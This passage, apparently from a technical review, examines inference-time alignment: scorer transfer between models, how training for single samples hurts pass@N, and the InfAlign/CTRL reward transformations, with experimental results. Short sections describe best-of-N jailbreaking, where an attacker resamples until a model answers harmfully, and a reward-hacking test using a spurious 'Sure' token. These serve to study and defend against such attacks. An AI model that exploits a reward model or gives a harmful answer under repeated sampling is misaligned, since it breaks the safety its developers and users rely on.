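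*Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler mapping for models that answer questions about images. It turns the scorer's k most probable tokens back into text, encodes that text with the base model's tokenizer and transfers the probabilities. A 1.5-billion-parameter scorer improved LLaVA-1.5 7B by 8.6% on one general benchmark, and the paper reports comparable gains on Qwen2.5-VL and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from other model families. But in the published algorithm, the model to be steered generates the scorer's training data. If a separate scorer was trained this way for each model, the results show that the token mapping works, but not that one scorer transfers between models.

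Ranking whole blocks avoids the problem because the decoder turns each candidate block into ordinary text, which the scorer processes with its own tokenizer to return a single number. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used a scorer built on Llama 3 to rank blocks written by Llama 2 models. The only complication is that a block may end mid-word, so it is safer to cut blocks at spaces or sentence endings.

Longer blocks also make the score depend less on which model writes the rest of the text. In the mathematics example, a scorer given only the first few words must predict whether the model will complete the derivation correctly. If the block includes the final answer, the scorer can score that answer directly.

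### What the transfer tests leave open

Scorers have transferred most clearly between models from the same family with similar training, on conversation and general instructions. Block ranking has also worked across families. The largest gap in size, from 1.1 to 70 billion parameters, produced the largest losses.

None of these transfer tests used a model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Such models could be harder to steer with a scorer trained on another model, because they differ in how often they notice and correct their own mistakes. An arithmetic slip may ruin the answer if a weak model continues from it, but make little difference if the model checks its work.

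Related studies give some reason to doubt that a scorer will work well on a different base model. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four types of reward model in 14 domains. Process reward models that write out their judgements did poorly, which the paper attributes partly to difficulty with long solutions that include self-correction. Outcome reward models that write out their judgements improved results in every domain. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that process rewards can be inaccurate on unfamiliar tasks, and treats uncertainty about the scorer and uncertainty about the policy as separate problems. Neither paper tests a fixed scorer on a new base model. A brief search in October 2026 found no such test on current models, although one may exist.

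To check a scorer without retraining it, an operator can take pairs of partial responses that the scorer rates differently, have the new model complete each one several times, and compare the average rewards. In the mathematics example, 50 completions of each opening would produce about 45 correct answers from the derivation and 30 from recall, enough to show that the scorer ranks them in the wrong order.

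## Why training for one sample can hurt when many are drawn

The methods so far leave the model fixed and change how a system samples from it. Developers also train models that they will later sample many times, which creates the mismatch described in the background section. Training usually scores one draw from the policy, but users receive the output of an inference-time procedure applied to the policy, such as best-of-N or a majority vote. A change to the weights can improve the single draw but make the procedure's output worse.

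Suppose a test has two problems. Model A always solves the first and never solves the second. Model B solves each problem 40% of the time. The system draws N samples for each problem, and a perfect checker returns a correct one if there is one. The score is pass@N, the average of 1 − (1−p)ᴺ over the problems, where p is the probability that one sample for that problem is correct.

| | One sample | Two samples | Eight samples |
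|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 64% | 98% |

Training for single-sample accuracy favours A. Drawing more samples can't help A, because all its answers to the second problem are wrong, but B overtakes A with two samples.

### The reverse case: rare failures

The same arithmetic works against a developer when someone resamples until the model misbehaves. A failure rate of 0.1% per draw, as in the earlier example, gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 draws. Lowering the rate to 0.01% cuts that chance to 9.5%, even though it improves the single-sample average by only 0.09 percentage points, which would barely register in ordinary training. Keeping the chance below 1% requires a failure rate of about one in 100,000.

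The spread of failures across prompts matters too. Suppose one model fails 0.1% of the time on every prompt, while another fails 10% of the time on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Their average failure rates are equal, so single-sample training doesn't favor either. After 1,000 draws per prompt, the first model has failed at least once on about 63% of prompts and the second on 1%. Confining failures to a few prompts is therefore better for safety, whereas in problem-solving a developer wants some chance of success on every problem.

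### Where the loss comes from

With only one problem there is no conflict, because pass@N rises whenever p rises. The tilted distribution causes no conflict either. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, tilting changes p to

p exp(λ) / [1 − p + p exp(λ)],

which is higher than p on every problem that the base model solves sometimes but not always. The exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective would therefore never lower pass@N. The harm arises because real training uses limited data and one set of weights for all problems.

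Part of the harm comes from training effort that goes to problems the model would already solve given many samples. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem in one sample, a small increase in p raises pass@N by N(1−p)ᴺ⁻¹ times as much. With N = 8, this factor is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.22 for one it solves 40% of the time. The same increase in p improves single-sample accuracy equally on both problems. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) gives the example of a model whose success rate on a problem rises from 50% to 90%, which is a large gain for one sample but a negligible one for pass@100, where success was already almost certain.

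The other part comes from uncertainty about which answer is right. Suppose that, across many problems a model cannot distinguish, one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%. Always giving the first answer maximises single-sample accuracy, but the system will then be right 60% of the time however many samples it draws. With eight samples and a perfect checker, the best policy gives the first answer with probability 51.4% on each sample. This lowers single-sample accuracy to 50.3% but raises pass@8 from 60% to 99.6%. In general, with N samples, the best odds of giving the first answer over the second are (0.6/0.4)^(1/(N−1)), which approach even odds as N grows.

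Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 maximises average accuracy, which pushes the model directly towards certainty. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, does so less directly. This loss is −log p, where p is now the probability the model gives to the reference answer. With unlimited fresh data, the optimum in this example would be to give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, which has a pass@8 of 99.3%. But developers fine-tune on a limited set of examples and often go through it several times. Each example has one reference answer, so the loss keeps falling until the model is certain of it. That confidence can carry over to new problems, where the model is often wrong.

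### Supervised fine-tuning and Direct Coverage Optimization

Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, observed this effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They fine-tuned it on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset to give answers without writing out any reasoning, and tested it on 500 others.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 (approx.) |
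|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| Epoch 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Epoch 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| Epoch 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Three more epochs of training raised single-sample accuracy by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 20 points. The same pattern appeared with a 70-billion-parameter model. As training went on, the 8-billion-parameter model gave more and more probability to its preferred answer on each test problem, but only a small share of its most confident answers were correct. Late in the first epoch, a training step on the easiest problems increased the pass@256 loss on the test set, while a step on harder problems still reduced it.

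Their remedy, Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO), replaces −log p with

−log(1 − (1−p)ᴺ),

which is the negative log-probability that at least one of N samples is the reference answer. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1−p)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 − (1−p)ᴺ].

At N = 1, F is always 1 and the method is ordinary fine-tuning. At N = 256, F is 0.88 for an example with p = 0.1%, 0.21 at p = 1% and about 0.00003 at p = 5%. An example therefore has almost no effect on training once p is several times 1/N. This applies to many examples, so the program replaces those with a very small F to keep the batch from shrinking.

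Results were best when the N used in training was close to the number of samples drawn at test time, so a developer has to know roughly how many samples the deployed system will draw.

The effect was much weaker when the model wrote out its reasoning. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so p becomes a sum over all of them, which the researchers estimated by sampling. With ordinary fine-tuning, pass@64 was 61.7% after three epochs and 60.9% after five, a change within the margin of error. DCO with N = 64 reached 64.3% after five epochs, but its single-sample accuracy was 7.8%, compared with 9.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The large decline in the table is therefore weak evidence about models that reason before answering, although the trade-off between pass@64 and single-sample accuracy remains.

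Formal proofs fit the theory better, because a proof assistant checks them almost perfectly. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write proofs one step at a time. Applying DCO to whole proofs raised the success rate on the MiniF2F benchmark from 37.4% to 38.7% with about 4,000 attempts. They then applied the weight F to each step separately, with a smaller number, N_eff, in place of N. This keeps the probability of any one step from rising much above 1/N_eff, so the model explores about N_eff options at each point. A four-step proof then has a probability of roughly 1/N_eff⁴. At N_eff = 8, that is about one in 4,000, compared with about one in 260,000 for a six-step proof. Exploring widely therefore helps the model find unusual short proofs but makes it miss long ones.

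The best single setting reached 39.5%. Pooling the attempts of five models with different values of N_eff reached 43.6%, while the ordinary model reached 39.5% with the same total number of attempts. Most of the benefit came from combining models that search differently. Matching one model to the sampling budget added only about two points.

Ousherovitch and Tewari repeated the direct-answer experiment with a different model, Mistral 7B. Training for N = 64 lowered single-sample accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5% and raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6%. This supports the basic trade-off, though the result again comes from a model that answers without reasoning.

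### Reinforcement learning and the base model's lead at large N

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for the same problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. They compared trained models with the base models they were trained from, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at N = 128.

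In a controlled run, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The table shows the results on 821 test problems from the Omni-MATH dataset.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

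Pass@256 fell mainly because training continued after the gains in pass@1 had slowed. The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

The paper's claim that base models consistently do better at large N is also too general. In its comparison of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, using GRPO's results from step 150, three of the trained models matched or slightly beat the base model's pass@256 on the same test set. All six beat it on MATH-500, an easier benchmark where the base model already solved 96.2% of problems.

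Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but does not create new ones. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in at least one sample, including all 19 that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check used only two problems.

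Yue and colleagues tried to restore the lost variety by raising the sampling temperature until the trained model's output had as much entropy as the base model's. This improved pass@N slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. Adding a small KL penalty during training left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@N curve above the base model's, presumably because the stronger model supplied solutions that the base model rarely or never wrote.

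### Can more training widen what a model solves?

Several later papers accept that pass@N often falls but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that standard training mostly uses problems that the model can already solve when many samples are drawn. Training often draws eight responses per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours.

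In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model was trained for 20 epochs, and the share of training problems it solved at least seven times out of eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The same run also solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost more problems than it gained, so the average hid the gains. Some of these changes are due to chance. A problem that a model solves 0.1% of the time goes unsolved in 77% of batches of 256 attempts, so it can easily seem gained or lost when the model hasn't changed. A second experiment gives more convincing evidence of gains. The researchers trained only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, so training could only make those answers less likely.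 On the harder benchmarks, pass@256 rose above the base model's level.

The difficulty of the training problems may also matter. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built arithmetic word problems of known length and trained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on these problems but never pass@128. When they applied it to problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20. This could explain why results on familiar mathematics benchmarks differ from results on new synthetic tasks. However, the models had only 100 million parameters, and the tasks were much more uniform than real mathematics.

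More training steps with the same recipe made pass@256 worse in both runs above. This counts against a common objection to Yue and colleagues' result, reported in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), that many studies stop after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to find new solutions. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that even with a recipe designed for long training, performance stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. It improved again when they drew 512 responses per problem instead of 16.

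Their explanation is that when training raises the probability of the correct options sampled in a batch, it can take probability from correct options the batch missed. In their analysis, an option with probability p contributes p²(1−p)ᴺ to this effect on average, which shrinks as the number of samples in the batch, N, grows. In a simulation with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, training with small batches made some correct tokens less likely, while training with very large batches made all of them more likely. The simulation covers a single choice of token, so it leaves out interference between problems that share a model's weights.

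*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a middle position. It examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each within 64 samples. Short training mostly taught the model to present its answers properly, while sustained training also improved its reasoning modestly. The problems were easy, so the results provide little evidence about whether training can reach solutions that a base model almost never finds.

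Together, the replies undermine the claim that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities. They don't remove the mismatch, because the successful remedies change which problems the model trains on or how many responses it samples during training.

### Lucky guesses and imperfect checkers

A high pass@N does not always mean that a model can solve the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. If the base model's lead came from guesses, it would be right for training to remove them.

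Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems had at least one valid solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base model's successes, but these samples are too small to confirm its lead. The same reversal appeared in the programming results, which are stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

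The objection applies more strongly to the direct-answer experiment of Chen, Raventós and colleagues. Their model is right 4.4% of the time on one attempt and 82.5% of the time within about 4,000 attempts, but it writes no reasoning that anyone could check. Part of the 82.5% probably reflects how widely the model guesses.

Pass@N also assumes a checker that recognises a correct answer. Proof assistants come close to this, and good software tests can too, but nothing similar exists for advice or essays. Yue and colleagues use pass@N to measure what a model could solve and do not present it as a measure of practical usefulness. In the two-problem example, a system that picked one of model B's eight answers at random would be right 40% of the time, and model A would still be better. B is the better choice only if the system picks a correct answer in at least 51% of the batches that contain one.

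Small checking errors matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model is right in 1% of samples, and a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, about ten correct and ten wrong answers pass, so the final choice is right only about half the time, although pass@1,000 is almost 100%. If the model is right in 0.1% of samples, about one correct answer passes along with ten wrong ones.

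A majority vote needs no checker, but it favours policies whose wrong answers vary. If model B's wrong answers all differ, its 40% chance of a correct answer is enough to win the vote. If they all agree, they outnumber the correct ones, and drawing more samples makes the result worse. Ousherovitch and Tewari point out that an answer with a probability of 35% is likely to win when its closest rival has 10%, so training it towards 100% gains little. The right training objective therefore depends on the selection rule as well as on N.

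### Long reasoning and parallel products

Many recent models use extra computation within a single response by writing a long chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning rewards the answer at the end of that chain, so training already accounts for this serial computation. The mismatch arises when a system draws several chains in parallel and then selects or combines them. Yue and colleagues found the same reversal even with DeepCoder-14B, a programming model whose responses could run to 32,000 tokens.

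Several developers announced products of this kind in 2025 but disclosed little about selection. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described GPT-5 pro as using parallel computation when it answers a request. xAI described Grok 4 Heavy similarly, as considering several hypotheses at once. Neither announcement gave the number of samples or the rule for choosing among them. Google said that Deep Think in the Gemini app generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. Google also said it had developed reinforcement-learning techniques to encourage the model to use these longer reasoning paths, so its training may already anticipate the procedure to some extent.

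In *Claude's extended thinking* (February 2025), Anthropic reported results on difficult science questions, obtained with the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. It said that the deployed Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not offer this kind of parallel sampling.

A system that combines ideas from several chains, instead of selecting one as best-of-N does, may produce a good final answer from responses that are each wrong. Pass@N therefore doesn't measure how useful a model's responses are to such a system. Outsiders can't tell whether single-sample training makes these products worse without knowing how they select or combine responses.

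## InfAlign: changing the reward to fit the procedure

InfAlign keeps the ordinary RLHF training algorithm but changes the reward it maximises. Balashankar and colleagues at Google presented it at ICML 2025. The developer must know in advance how the deployed system will sample, for example by returning the best of four responses. Training then rewards each response for how much it helps that procedure, which can differ greatly from how good the response is on its own.

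### The inference-time win rate

When a system applies an inference-time procedure T to a policy π, users receive responses from a distribution T_π. The inference-time win rate is how often a response from T_π beats a response from T applied to the base model. Under best-of-4, for example, the best of four responses from the trained model competes with the best of four from the base model. Because both models go through the same procedure, a policy identical to the base model wins 50% of the time under any procedure.

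InfAlign looks for the policy π that maximises

inference-time win rate − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL penalty applies to the policy itself, not to the output of the procedure. Balashankar and colleagues explain that a model trained to withstand repeated sampling by an attacker will also be used for other tasks with other procedures, so it should stay close to the base model in general. If the penalty instead compared T_π with T applied to the base model, a change of variables would turn the problem back into standard alignment. They also prove that, for a simple log-linear model, the KL penalty has the same effect as continuing to train on the original fine-tuning examples while also optimizing the reward.

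### Why changing the reward is enough

The first theoretical result is that for any procedure, base model and reward model, there is a transformed reward R for which ordinary RLHF produces the optimal InfAlign policy, π*. This follows from setting R = β log(π*/π_ref), since tilting the base model by R/β then gives π*. The same argument works for any policy that uses only responses the base model can produce. It proves that R exists but doesn't show how to find it, because this formula for R requires already knowing π*.

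The second result describes R through two equations that must hold together:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β),

R(x, y) = the derivative of the inference-time win rate with respect to π(y | x), evaluated at π = π*.

The second equation sets a response's reward equal to its marginal value, which is how much the win rate would rise if the policy gave that response slightly more probability. With no procedure, this is the calibrated reward u, the share of base-model responses that the response beats. Under best-of-4, extra probability on a median response adds little to the win rate because at least one of the other three samples is usually better.

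Solving each equation requires the solution of the other. Alternately updating the policy and the reward is impractical for a real language model, because each marginal value involves a sum over every possible response. Balashankar and colleagues add that the alternation might not reach the optimum. For best-of-N, the equations have only one solution, because the win rate is a concave function of the policy and the KL penalty makes the whole objective strictly concave. For worst-of-N, the win rate is convex, so there may be several solutions, some of which may be inferior.

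### The practical algorithm

The practical method is called CTRL, for calibrate-and-transform reinforcement learning. It replaces the unknown R with a fixed function Φ of the calibrated reward:

1. For each training prompt, sample K = 100 responses from the base model and score them with the reward model.
2. When the policy produces a response during training, estimate its u as the share of those 100 that it beats.
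3. Apply Φ, which the developer has chosen to suit the procedure.
4. Run PPO with Φ(u) as the reward and the usual KL penalty.

The first step happens once, before training. Balashankar and colleagues estimate that it takes about 29% of the total training computation when PPO runs for the equivalent of 80 epochs.

Calibration preserves the order of responses to the same prompt, and two reward models that rank the responses identically give them the same calibrated rewards. It also puts different prompts on a common scale. When the researchers scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts, the relationship between score and rank varied considerably from prompt to prompt, so the same gain in raw reward could raise a response above many others on one prompt and few on another.

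With 100 samples, the paper's bound guarantees that the estimates for a given prompt are all within 0.14 of the true values with 95% probability. Typical errors near the ends of the scale are much smaller, about 0.02 at the 95th percentile. But a steep transformation magnifies them. If Φ(u) = exp(10u), an error of 0.02 changes the reward by about 22%. The estimate also gives the maximum score to every response that beats all 100 samples, whether it belongs to the top 1% or the top 0.01%. This matters most when the deployed system draws many samples, because its choice then depends on differences among these top responses.

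### Comparing transformations on paper

Because the base model's calibrated rewards are uniformly distributed when rewards are continuous, a policy trained to the exact optimum for Φ has calibrated rewards with the density

f(u) = exp(Φ(u)/β) / [integral of exp(Φ(v)/β) from v = 0 to 1].

This formula does not depend on the prompt, the base model or the reward model. If the procedure uses only the ranking of responses, as best-of-N and worst-of-N do, a developer can compare transformations with one-dimensional integrals before training anything.

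Let F(u) be the probability that one response from the trained policy has a calibrated reward below u. The best of N such responses is below u with probability F(u)ᴺ, and the best of N base-model responses has density N uᴺ⁻¹. The trained model loses when its best response is below the base model's best, so

best-of-N win rate = 1 − N × integral of F(u)ᴺ uᴺ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.

The same reasoning for the lowest-scoring responses gives

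worst-of-N win rate = N × integral of (1 − F(u))ᴺ (1 − u)ᴺ⁻¹ from 0 to 1.

The KL divergence from the base model is the integral of f(u) log f(u).

Two policies with the same divergence, 0.193 nats, show how much the procedure can matter. One has density 2u, the distribution that results from imitating best-of-2, so F(u) = u². A single sample from it wins with probability equal to the average of u, which is 2/3, or 66.7%. Under best-of-4, the formula gives the same win rate, 1 − 4 × (1/12) = 2/3. The win rate stays the same for any N, because the best of N draws from this policy is equivalent to the best of 2N draws from the base model, which beats the best of N base draws two-thirds of the time.

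The other policy raises the probability of the base model's top tenth of responses from 10% to 32.8% and leaves relative probabilities unchanged within that tenth and within the rest. Its density is 3.28 on the top tenth and 0.747 elsewhere. A single sample wins 0.328 × 0.95 + 0.672 × 0.45 = 61.4% of the time, while under best-of-4 the policy wins about 74.5% of the time. It is therefore five points behind the policy with density 2u when evaluated on single samples, but eight points ahead under best-of-4, the procedure the system uses.

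The difference comes from how often four draws include a response from the top tenth. This happens 80% of the time with the second policy, 57% with density 2u and 34% with the base model. The second policy's mediocre responses do little harm because best-of-4 usually discards them.

### The exponential transformations

With responses reduced to a single number u, the two coupled equations become easy to solve by computer. For best-of-N, the slope of the ideal transformation is

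N² × [u × F(u)]ᴺ⁻¹.

At N = 1 the slope is always 1, so the plain calibrated reward is correct. At N = 4, the slope for a policy that still matches the base model is 16u⁶, so a small improvement to a median response counts 1/64 as much as the same improvement near the top. For worst-of-N, 1 − u and 1 − F(u) replace u and F(u), so improving the worst responses matters most.

The exact solution depends on β as well as N, so Balashankar and colleagues looked for simpler functions that work almost as well. For best-of-N they chose exp(tu) with t > 0, which is steepest at the top of the scale. For worst-of-N they chose −exp(tu) with t < 0, which is steepest at the bottom. In their calculations, t = 5 was nearly optimal for best-of-2 and t = 10 for best-of-4. The values for worst-of-2 and worst-of-4 were −5 and −10.

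The table applies the win-rate formulas to several policies, with β set so that each has a divergence of 0.193 nats. The transformation log u, which is used to imitate best-of-N, gives the density 2u at this divergence.

| Transformation or policy | One sample | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log u | 66.7% | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| u | 67.6% | 70.7% | 75.1% |
| Extra weight on the top tenth | 61.4% | 74.5% | 58.3% |
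| exp(10u) | 62.9% | 76.9% | 60.1% |
| −exp(−10u) | 63.0% | 59.3% | 81.9% |

The plain calibrated reward is best for a single sample, and each exponential transformation is best for the procedure it was designed for. But exp(10u) does poorly under worst-of-4, and −exp(−10u) does poorly under best-of-4. No reward in the table suits a company that gives its users the best of four responses but may also face attackers who resample until the model misbehaves.

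### Training against someone who resamples

Balashankar and colleagues use worst-of-N to model best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that keeps sampling, often with small changes to the prompt, until the model gives a harmful answer. The defender cannot control N or the selection rule, so training has to improve the worst responses.

The win rate understates how much the choice of reward can matter for safety. In the table, −exp(−10u) beats log u by only 1.7 points under worst-of-4. Suppose instead that an attack succeeds if any of 1,000 samples belongs to the worst 1% of the base model's responses. The base model would almost certainly fail. The policy for log u would fail about 9.5% of the time, and the one for −exp(−10u) about 0.2%.

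These probabilities hold only if training reaches the exact optimum and the reward model ranks the harmful responses lowest. In practice, 100 calibration samples contain on average only one response from the worst 1%, and the policy rarely produces such responses during training, so there is little information about the rare failures that a persistent attacker looks for.

### Experiments with PaLM 2

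Balashankar and colleagues tested CTRL with PaLM 2-S, a smaller PaLM 2 model, as both the base model and the starting point for the reward models. They used Anthropic's dialogue data for helpfulness and harmlessness, and summaries of Reddit posts. They compared CTRL with IPO, BoNBoN, BOND, and PPO with the uncalibrated reward. They trained each at several values of β and compared win rates at similar KL divergences.

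A larger model, PaLM 2-M, judged the results. It agreed with the recorded human preferences 76% to 78% of the time on the three datasets, about as often as human annotators agree with one another.

| Task | Procedure | Transformation | Largest reported gain over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Best-of-4 | exp(10u) | 3% |
| Summarisation | Best-of-4 | exp(10u) | 8% |
| Harmlessness | Worst-of-4 | −exp(−10u) | 5% |

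Some of the gain may not come from anticipating the procedure. With Φ(u) = u and a single sample, CTRL already beat the rival methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, so calibration or a better-tuned training run may explain part of its lead there. On summarisation, it only matched the best rivals with a single sample, so the 8% gain under best-of-4 is the strongest evidence for the transformation itself. The description of the harmlessness result is unclear, because it refers to calibration by each prompt's median reward instead of by rank among 100 samples.

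The developer's guess about N did not have to be exact. On helpfulness, exp(5u) did better than exp(10u) under best-of-2, as the calculations predicted, and worse under best-of-4. Both beat every competing method at N = 2, 4 and 32. In theory, the simple policy with extra weight on the top tenth behaves similarly. It wins 68.2% of the time at N = 2 and 76.9% at N = 32, so it beats density 2u whenever the system draws more than one sample. A wrong guess does more harm when the developer trains for several samples and then deploys with one.

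CTRL also helped with rewind-and-repeat. The researchers set the reward threshold at the 85th percentile of the base model's rewards and allowed up to 32 attempts. The exponential transformations again outperformed the rival methods on helpfulness. Rewind-and-repeat falls outside the theory for calibrated procedures because its threshold depends on the base model's rewards rather than on ranks within the trained policy.

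In another comparison, the researchers restricted GRPO to responses sampled from the fixed base model and gave both methods the same total number of reward calculations. CTRL did better under best-of-4, and the two performed similarly with a single sample. GRPO normally samples from the policy as it improves, so this comparison does not test CTRL against standard GRPO.

Balashankar and colleagues also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking. They added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the reward model's training data, then added it to the rejected responses in the test data. The calibrated reward model stayed more accurate than the uncalibrated one. This is puzzling, because calibration as they define it does not change which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, except by creating ties. The difference probably comes from how they trained the calibrated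 model, so the test does not show that ranking responses against 100 samples would protect a reward model from such errors.

### Where the assumptions fail

CTRL's theory covers only procedures that select by rank under a reward model. A majority vote depends on how many responses agree, so two equally good answers can have very different marginal values if one is common and the other rare. The general equations still apply to a vote, but no fixed function of u captures its effect. The same is true of systems that combine ideas from several responses.

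Rewards are not continuous when answers are simply right or wrong. If the base model solves a problem with probability p, every correct answer has u = 1 − p/2 and every wrong one has u = (1 − p)/2, so u is no longer uniformly distributed and the calculations above do not apply. The transformation still pushes training in a reasonable direction, towards hard problems. With exp(10u), the gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer is about 55 times as large on a problem the model solves 10% of the time as on one it solves 90% of the time. For tasks with right-or-wrong answers, though, it is simpler to optimise the chance of success over several samples directly, as Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) do in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*.

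A more serious assumption is that the same reward trains the policy, selects among its responses and defines what counts as a win. Training for best-of-N adds a second round of selection by the same reward model, which can worsen the over-optimization that Sriraman and Block analysed. In the earlier example, where the reward model ranks one bad response in 1,000 first, best-of-4 returns that response 0.4% of the time from the base model, 0.8% after training with log u to 0.193 nats, and 2.4% after training with exp(10u). The exp(10u) transformation makes the best use of four samples, but it also amplifies the reward model's errors at the top of the scale the most.

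The experiments test this only partly. The judge was a separate model, so it could catch some of the reward model's mistakes, but it came from the same model family and was trained on the same kind of preference data, so it may have shared others. No humans evaluated the outputs, and N did not exceed 32, even though such errors do more damage as N rises.

### Calibrated rewards on other models

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, developed the same calibrated reward for a different purpose. Their method, QRPO, fits the policy directly to the formula for the tilted distribution. The usual obstacle is the normalising constant Z, which depends on rare responses with high rewards. For normally distributed rewards with β = 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples. With the calibrated reward, Z is the same for every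 prompt:

Z = β × (exp(1/β) − 1).

Training then minimises the squared difference between β log(π/π_ref) and u − β log Z. Unlike PPO, it can use existing responses instead of sampling new ones from the policy.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, QRPO reached length-corrected win rates of 50.6% and 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained on each of two datasets, compared with 49.2% and 47.0% for SimPO, the next-best method. With Mistral 7B, QRPO was 0.4 points ahead of SimPO on one dataset and level with it on the other. On LeetCode programming problems, the model trained with QRPO passed 32.7% of the tests on average, compared with 30.2% for Direct Preference Optimization and 20.9% before training. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method to tune them equally, so these results are good evidence that calibrated rewards work well on models other than PaLM 2. All the evaluations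 used single samples, so they do not test whether transforming the reward helps best-of-N.

QRPO needed far fewer calibration samples than CTRL, and its best chat models used only one or three per prompt. So few would not be enough for the exponential transformations. With one calibration sample, the estimate of u is either 0 or 1, and the average of exp(10 × estimate) is 1 − u + u × exp(10). This is a straight line in u, so the transformation would only change the reward's scale. With four samples, a median response would receive an average reward of 1,887 instead of the intended 148, where the maximum is about 22,000. With 100 samples, the average would be 168.

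Matrenok and colleagues also show that, for a class of increasing transformations, the choice of transformation stops affecting the optimal policy when β is small enough. A small β concentrates the policy on responses near u = 1, where any smooth curve is close to a straight line. The advantage of exp(10u) over plain u should therefore be largest at modest divergences and fade as the policy moves further from the base model.

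### Several rewards and procedures at once

In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) criticise CTRL as limited to best-of-N-type procedures, win rates and a single reward. Their alternative re-estimates each response's marginal value at every training step, using the responses GRPO has just sampled. It therefore works on the coupled equations during training instead of choosing Φ in advance.

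For best-of-N, the calculation only requires sorting the rewards of the sampled responses. The highest-scoring response gets a training reward of zero. Each lower response gets the training reward of the one just above it, minus the gap between their original rewards multiplied by N qᴺ⁻¹, where q is the share of sampled responses scoring at or below the lower of the two. With N = 4 and four responses scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4, the training rewards are −2.25, −2.19, −1.69 and 0. The largest gap is between the best response and the second best, while the two worst are almost equal because best-of-4 would rarely return either.

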